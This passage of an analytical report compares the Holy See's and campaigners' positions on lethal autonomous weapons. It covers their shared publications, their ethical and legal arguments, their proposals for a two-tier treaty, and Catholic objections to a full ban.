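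The closest thing to a shared publication is a working paper from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body near Geneva. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021) combines essays by the Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert with four Holy See documents from 2014 to 2016. Two members of the Holy See's mission wrote the editorial, so the paper was a joint product of the Foundation and the mission. No campaign group contributed.

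The Campaign then republished the paper on its website, on a page titled *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, and introduced it as containing "all of the Holy See's UN statements on killer robots". That is inaccurate, since Tomasi's speeches of November 2013 and November 2014 are missing. Campaigners were promoting the Holy See's work, and there is no sign that they helped to produce it.

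### Bishops' conferences

The bishops of England and Wales have taken up the cause in the most detail. They support a binding treaty and, until states agree one, a moratorium on development and use. They also call on Catholics to urge the British government, which has resisted new rules, not to invest further in these weapons. They mainly cite popes, Holy See diplomats and UN documents, and do not cite the Campaign. They are still connected to it through Malcolm McMahon, the archbishop of Liverpool and president of Pax Christi UK, who signed the 2014 declaration.

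The US bishops came to the subject later. Their justice and peace committee called for limits on drone killings in 2015, but Sadowski reported in August 2021 that it had not specifically addressed autonomous weapons. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB) in 2026, calls the weapons a "grave development" and explains Leo's teaching on them. It does not mention the Campaign or ask Congress for a particular law. Both conferences were following the Holy See's lead, so their statements are better evidence of its influence within the Church than of cooperation with campaigners.

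### How campaigners use papal authority

Campaigners have used papal statements to press governments. In its May 2026 article on Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Human Rights Watch quoted the pope on keeping human control over lethal force, along with an earlier warning by Francis and the 2023 interfaith appeal. It then urged undecided states to "take into account the Vatican, other countries, and civil society organizations". Human Rights Watch presented the Campaign's demand for a treaty alongside these quotations, but in the sentences it quoted from the encyclical, Leo calls for human responsibility and strict ethical limits and does not mention a treaty.

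There is no clear example of the Campaign making a similar appeal around the review conference in November 2026, even though Leo had urged a ban the month before.

The Holy See has given campaigners less credit than it did in Dublin. In August 2024, it welcomed a recent conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna as a sign of a growing "conscience publique", or public conscience, "that cannot be ignored". Years of campaigning probably contributed to that awareness, but the Holy See's diplomats did not name the Campaign in the passage. The Holy See (2025) also connected the issue to landmines, criticising countries that had withdrawn from the 1997 treaty and then warning about weapons without meaningful human control. On that occasion it backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty.

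### Did any of this move a government?

There is no documented case of a government changing its position on autonomous weapons because of a papal statement, an interfaith appeal or Catholic lobbying. The number of states in favour of a binding instrument has grown since 2014, but the UN Secretary-General, other governments and secular campaigners were also pressing for one, so the influence of religious groups is hard to separate from theirs.

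Between April 2025 and May 2026, when Human Rights Watch made its appeal, the campaigners' count of states in favour of a binding instrument rose by only one. Support for negotiating from the CCW's draft text grew much faster in the year from September 2025. The encyclical came out during that year, but nothing shows that it caused the increase.

The most powerful opponents have not changed their position. Zengarini reported in December 2021 that the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia were slowing progress, which disappointed the Holy See's representative, John Putzer. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) describes another appeal in February 2026, a month after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, circulated a memo as part of a drive to speed up military AI. One signatory of the 2014 declaration came from the Russian Orthodox Church's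 Moscow Patriarchate, but Russia later became one of the treaty's most persistent opponents.

Landmine Monitor records that Britain, France and Germany changed their positions on important points about cluster munitions just before or during the Dublin talks. But it also describes years of research on civilian casualties and a broad partnership of governments and campaigners, so the Holy See's share of the credit is uncertain even in this case.

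Frerichs expected the major powers to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons at first. He compared the effort to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force without any nuclear-armed state. Catholics still disagree about a treaty, despite the pope's authority. Robert Latiff, a Catholic and retired US Air Force major general who teaches ethics at the University of Notre Dame, told Sadowski that existing law was sufficient and that a treaty would be almost impossible to verify.

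## Where do the Holy See and the campaigners agree, and where do they differ?

The Holy See and the Campaign now ask for much the same two-tier treaty. They also share most of their reasons, although the Holy See puts more weight on what a moral decision is and campaigners put more on what the law requires. They disagree about exactly which weapons to ban, an international body for AI, and war itself. Some other apparent differences, such as how readily each criticises a government by name, come from their different roles.

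### The Holy See's reasons in 2015

The Holy See made its fullest ethical case in Tomasi's April 2015 speech (Vatican Radio, 2015) and the ten-page paper that accompanied it. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint the paper.

Much of the case depends on prudence, which in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas is the virtue of applying general principles to particular situations. The laws of war require it constantly, since an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The Holy See compared the officer who does this to a judge, who has to fill gaps in the law, interpret vague terms and occasionally break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. It asked how anyone could "programme systems that should transgress their own rules".

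The argument is strongest on proportionality, because military gain and civilian deaths have no common unit. It is weaker now as a prediction about machines, because AI systems handle vague language and context far better than they did in 2015. It is no longer enough to say that interpretation cannot be programmed.

Tomasi also argued that responsibility and intention require a person. The authority that deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for its actions, but can always blame a bug, a design fault or a scrambled signal. The Holy See feared that this impunity would attract buyers. Intention matters because of the principle of double effect, which Catholic moralists apply to acts with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires, among other things, that the person acting intend only the good consequence, and a machine has no intentions to examine.

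A critic could answer that the commander who launches the weapon has intentions. In its paper, the Holy See quotes a legal maxim that supports this objection, that whoever acts through another acts himself. The argument therefore shows that autonomy makes it easier to evade responsibility, which is a weaker claim than Tomasi's 2014 warning of an "accountability vacuum".

Tomasi's remaining main argument was that nobody can fully predict what these weapons will do, because logic limits what anyone can guarantee about a program. The Holy See concluded that any lethal weapon must stay under "absolute human supervision", a standard that is hard to apply. Its working paper of April 2016 was more practical. In it, the Holy See said human control could be "significant" if a person could switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the robot worked in a closed and fully known environment, and all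 its possible behaviours were known. The Holy See also expressed concern there about robots with non-lethal weapons, which Tomasi had left out of his call for a prohibition.

Other arguments in the 2015 paper are less common in disarmament debates. The Holy See cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens the moral conscience. It argued that a soldier may be moved by an enemy's suffering, and that such moments sometimes lead to talks or reconciliation. After a war, it said, the victor's robots could hang over the defeated population like a "sword of Damocles" and make a lasting peace harder. The Holy See also warned that robotic weapons would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and use up money needed for health and education.

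### Popes Francis and Leo XIV

At the G7 summit in 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban and said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". In ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, Craig Hesketh recalls that Francis began his speech with the first flint knives, which people used both to cut hides and to kill each other. Francis was concerned with more than war. That August, the Holy See reminded diplomats that he believed human dignity itself depends on "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make.

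Leo XIV developed this in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026. He wrote that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concluded that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, according to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. This argument is stronger than the one about programming because it does not depend on how well a machine performs. Leo also feared that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", when force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He added that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, a statement Nation Thailand also reports.

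On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo appealed for a ban and opposed giving machines legal personhood, because it would leave victims facing "a faceless entity" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, Newsweek). Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, had warned against an "electronic personality" for robots years earlier in their editorial for the Caritas in Veritate volume.

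### The campaigners' reasons

Human Rights Watch started with legal arguments. In *Losing Humanity*, it argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers, and could leave victims with nobody to hold to account. It later added arguments from human rights, including the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity, and said that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

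Nearly all of this has a counterpart in Tomasi's speeches, though the emphasis differs. On accountability, Human Rights Watch asks whether a court could convict a commander who neither foresaw nor could have prevented an unlawful killing. The Holy See is at least as concerned with how being able to hide behind a machine affects people's consciences.

Their arguments come closest on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war since 1899. The clause keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch treats the clause as a legal reason for a ban. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who succeeded Tomasi in Geneva, asked the expert group how autonomous weapons could respond to either standard, as McIntyre reported for Catholic News Service. Mauri argues that the clause may give legal standing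 to the Holy See's moral objection. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only help to interpret other rules.

They differ more deeply over war itself. In March 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's current representative in Geneva, told the expert group that the Holy See was committed to abolishing war (Vatican News, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). Human Rights Watch generally takes no position on whether a country should go to war, and presses all sides to obey the same rules once fighting starts. The Holy See's diplomats do not insist on abolishing war in treaty talks. During the week of the review conference, Cardinal Michael Czerny said that Leo considered just war theory outdated, but InfoVaticana notes that the Holy See's paper for the conference did not address that debate and dealt only with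 humanitarian law.

### Would a machine that obeyed the law be acceptable?

The Holy See would still object to a machine that obeyed the laws of war perfectly. Tomasi said this in 2014. In the 2015 paper's example, a robot could distinguish civilians from soldiers and respect proportionality, yet still traumatise the people living under it, who would never know when it might strike. If such a machine existed, the arguments from prudence and unpredictability would be much weaker, but Leo's argument from conscience would be unaffected.

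Human Rights Watch reaches the same conclusion as the Holy See by appealing to dignity and the Martens Clause. People such as Arkin disagree with both, because they think well-designed machines might behave better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If the machines did, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The Holy See answered in 2015 that a well-trained officer who is sensitive to human values can reduce the barbarity of war. That is true of good officers, but robots should be compared with the soldiers armies actually have. Abi Ghanem and Saldi give a better answer. They argue that governments find it easier to justify losing a robot than a soldier, so they may go to war more readily, and that an enemy who faces only robots will look for people to attack, especially civilians. Total deaths could then rise even if each strike were more careful, but Abi Ghanem and Saldi offer no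 data on whether this would happen.

### What each side wants in a treaty

By 2021, the Campaign and Human Rights Watch had settled on a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or that target people, and regulate the rest to keep them under human control, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The ban on targeting people follows from the argument about dignity, since such a weapon identifies a human being as a pattern in sensor data and kills on that basis.

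The Holy See reached a similar position in stages. Tomasi called for a prohibition in 2015, and in April 2016 Jurkovič asked for one that covered both development and use. He repeated the appeal in November 2018, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). By December 2021 the Holy See was calling for a legally binding instrument. In September 2023 its foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, also sought a moratorium until negotiations ended, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). In March 2024 Balestrero urged the expert group to prioritize both prohibition and regulation, about three years after campaigners had adopted this two-tier approach.

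The idea of two tiers was not entirely new to the Holy See. In their editorial, Abi Ghanem and Saldi distinguished controlled, supervised, autonomous and "innovative" robots, the last of which can go beyond the aims people set for them. They wanted states to consider prohibiting armed innovative robots, but did not oppose armed robots that a person still supervised. In one speech, however, the Holy See Mission did not mention two tiers and simply backed a treaty, to be concluded by 2026, prohibiting lethal systems "that operate without human control or supervision".

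The Holy See made its most detailed proposal, a moratorium combined with a two-tier treaty, in its working paper for the November 2026 review conference. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026) reports that the paper is dated 19 November, a day before the conference was due to end. It therefore probably came too late to shape the negotiations much. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See wants "a clear and specific prohibition" on LAWS aimed at people, and on any "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

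The paper also includes newer arguments from the Holy See, which warned that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact unpredictably and set off a rapid escalation. According to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), it added that relying too heavily on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgement even under formal oversight. Campaigners make the same point when they insist that control be "meaningful". In a March 2026 briefing quoted by Hesketh, the US Defense Department held that human judgement over force "does not require manual human control of the weapon system". Neither the Holy See nor the campaigners would accept broad human involvement in planning as a substitute for judgement over the attack itself.

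The Holy See and the campaigners would both ban weapons that target people, but they differ on the second category they would ban. For the campaigners, it is weapons that a person cannot control, while the Holy See's wording covers weapons likely to kill someone by accident. The table below applies these two tests to four imagined weapons.

| Imagined weapon | Holy See's 2026 wording | The campaigners' approach |
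|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks people | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| A system that attacks tanks in a closed area, with an operator who can stop it | Regulate | Regulate |
| The same system in a town, where it is likely to hit bystanders | Prohibit | Regulate, unless the setting makes control impossible |
| An unpredictable system that attacks uncrewed boats far from any people | Regulate | Prohibit |

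Taken literally, the Holy See's test is stricter in the third case than the laws of war, which allow some incidental civilian deaths if they are proportionate. Its diplomats may have meant only deaths that result from a loss of control, which would bring its position closer to the campaigners'.

Systems that select tanks as targets pose a difficulty for the Holy See, because tanks have crews and Leo wrote that no one may entrust a lethal decision to a machine. Regulating these systems instead of banning them is consistent with his statement only if the rules require a person to make that decision. Campaigners face a similar difficulty, since they also object to machines taking life but would ban outright only the systems that target people directly or escape control.

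### Which other differences hold up?

The Campaign has long wanted negotiations in a forum that every state can join and no single state can block. The CCW is not such a forum, but in 2026 the Campaign asked governments to use it. Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* said they "must mandate negotiations" at the review conference, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that 66 of the states ready to negotiate were parties to the convention. The Holy See has usually addressed its demands to the CCW too, but it supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty without insisting on a particular forum, and it helped lead the cluster munitions talks after they left the CCW. Unlike the Holy See, campaigners argue openly for an alternative to the CCW, partly out of self-interest, because the CCW can exclude them.

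The Holy See and the Campaign may have cooperated more closely on the mandate for talks than their public statements suggest. De La Rochefoucauld wrote in her introduction to the Holy See's documents that its mission had been "actively involved" from the beginning with the Campaign, the International Committee of the Red Cross and some partner states in proposing a strong mandate for a treaty banning LAWS. She directed the Foundation that published the volume with the mission's help, so she was well placed to know, but she gave no examples.

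The Holy See does not always join other governments' initiatives. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint working paper on the talks on behalf of 44 states, and the Holy See was not one of them. Its absence is only weak evidence of disagreement, because it often submits its own papers.

**An international body for AI.** In 2021, the Holy See proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, and it revived the idea in its 2026 paper. InfoVaticana describes a body that would supervise the development of autonomous weapons. The Holy See also wanted to promote peaceful uses of AI, so the closest model is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In October 2026, Leo asked more generally for "effective international institutions"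 and independent oversight. The Holy See differs from the Campaign here, because the Campaign's core treaty demands do not include such a body. The body would not conflict with those demands and might help verify a treaty, but states would have to agree to create it while they are still arguing about the treaty's rules.

Since 2023, the Holy See has repeatedly called for a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons, while campaigners have concentrated on getting treaty negotiations started. States have given themselves until 2028 to work on a text, and a moratorium has the advantage that each government could adopt one alone in the meantime. However, the states that resist a treaty are unlikely to do so.

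Human Rights Watch worries about autonomous weapons in law enforcement and border control as well as in war, and the CCW is a poor place to deal with policing or border control. The Holy See has said much less about these uses. Its 2015 paper discusses armed robots in civilian life, but mainly their use by terrorists and criminals. Leo's principle is wide enough to include the police, since he wants human oversight of all decisions "affecting human life, freedom, and the use of force".

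Campaigners stress that target recognition may be biased, working worse for some groups of people than for others. Pope Leo has also criticised discriminatory algorithms alongside autonomous weapons, according to *Magnifica Humanitas*, published by SECAM, the African bishops' association. But bias is not central to the Holy See's case. PCh24.pl reports that the Holy See's 2026 paper rejects any reduction of a person to data or an algorithmic classification, so an unbiased classifier would not resolve the objection.

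Campaigners regularly name the states that block progress, while the Holy See's diplomats usually do not. In August 2024 Balestrero lamented that armies test new weapons on real battlefields, but he did not name the governments in the passages that Catholic News Agency (2024) quoted. This difference comes from their roles, since the Holy See tries to stay neutral in political disputes.

PAX and Pax Christi International are closer to the Campaign on all these practical questions. Pax Christi International supported the Campaign's two-part demand in 2023, almost a year before Balestrero spoke of prohibition and regulation together. Its reasons, however, are closer to the Holy See's, since both draw on Catholic teaching and see a ban as part of a wider effort to end war. PAX, which has a mixed religious background and long experience of secular coalitions, is further from the Holy See in its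 reasons.

### The Catholic case against a full ban

Some Catholics share the pope's moral concern but doubt that it requires a complete ban. In an article, Word on Fire, a US Catholic media organisation, argues for strict regulation and "potentially a partial ban", depending on the context. It agrees that machines should not be entrusted with life-and-death decisions.

A stronger version of the argument is based on self-defence. Catholic teaching has long allowed governments to defend their people, and Tomasi himself called it "understandable and legitimate" to reduce the risk to one's own soldiers. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve every shot. If an autonomous system can protect the crew without endangering civilians, it is hard to see why a Catholic should oppose it.

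The two-tier approach largely meets this objection. A system that shoots down missiles does not target people, and in most settings it would be regulated rather than banned, unless it was likely to cause accidental deaths. The remaining dispute is about weapons that select human beings, for which the Holy See does not accept that military advantage can justify an exception. *Machines must never decide over life and death* (Nass, 2026) defends the Holy See's position by arguing that a machine has neither a conscience nor any understanding of human dignity. A defender of partial bans would have to explain why those deficiencies matter in some attacks on people but not in others.
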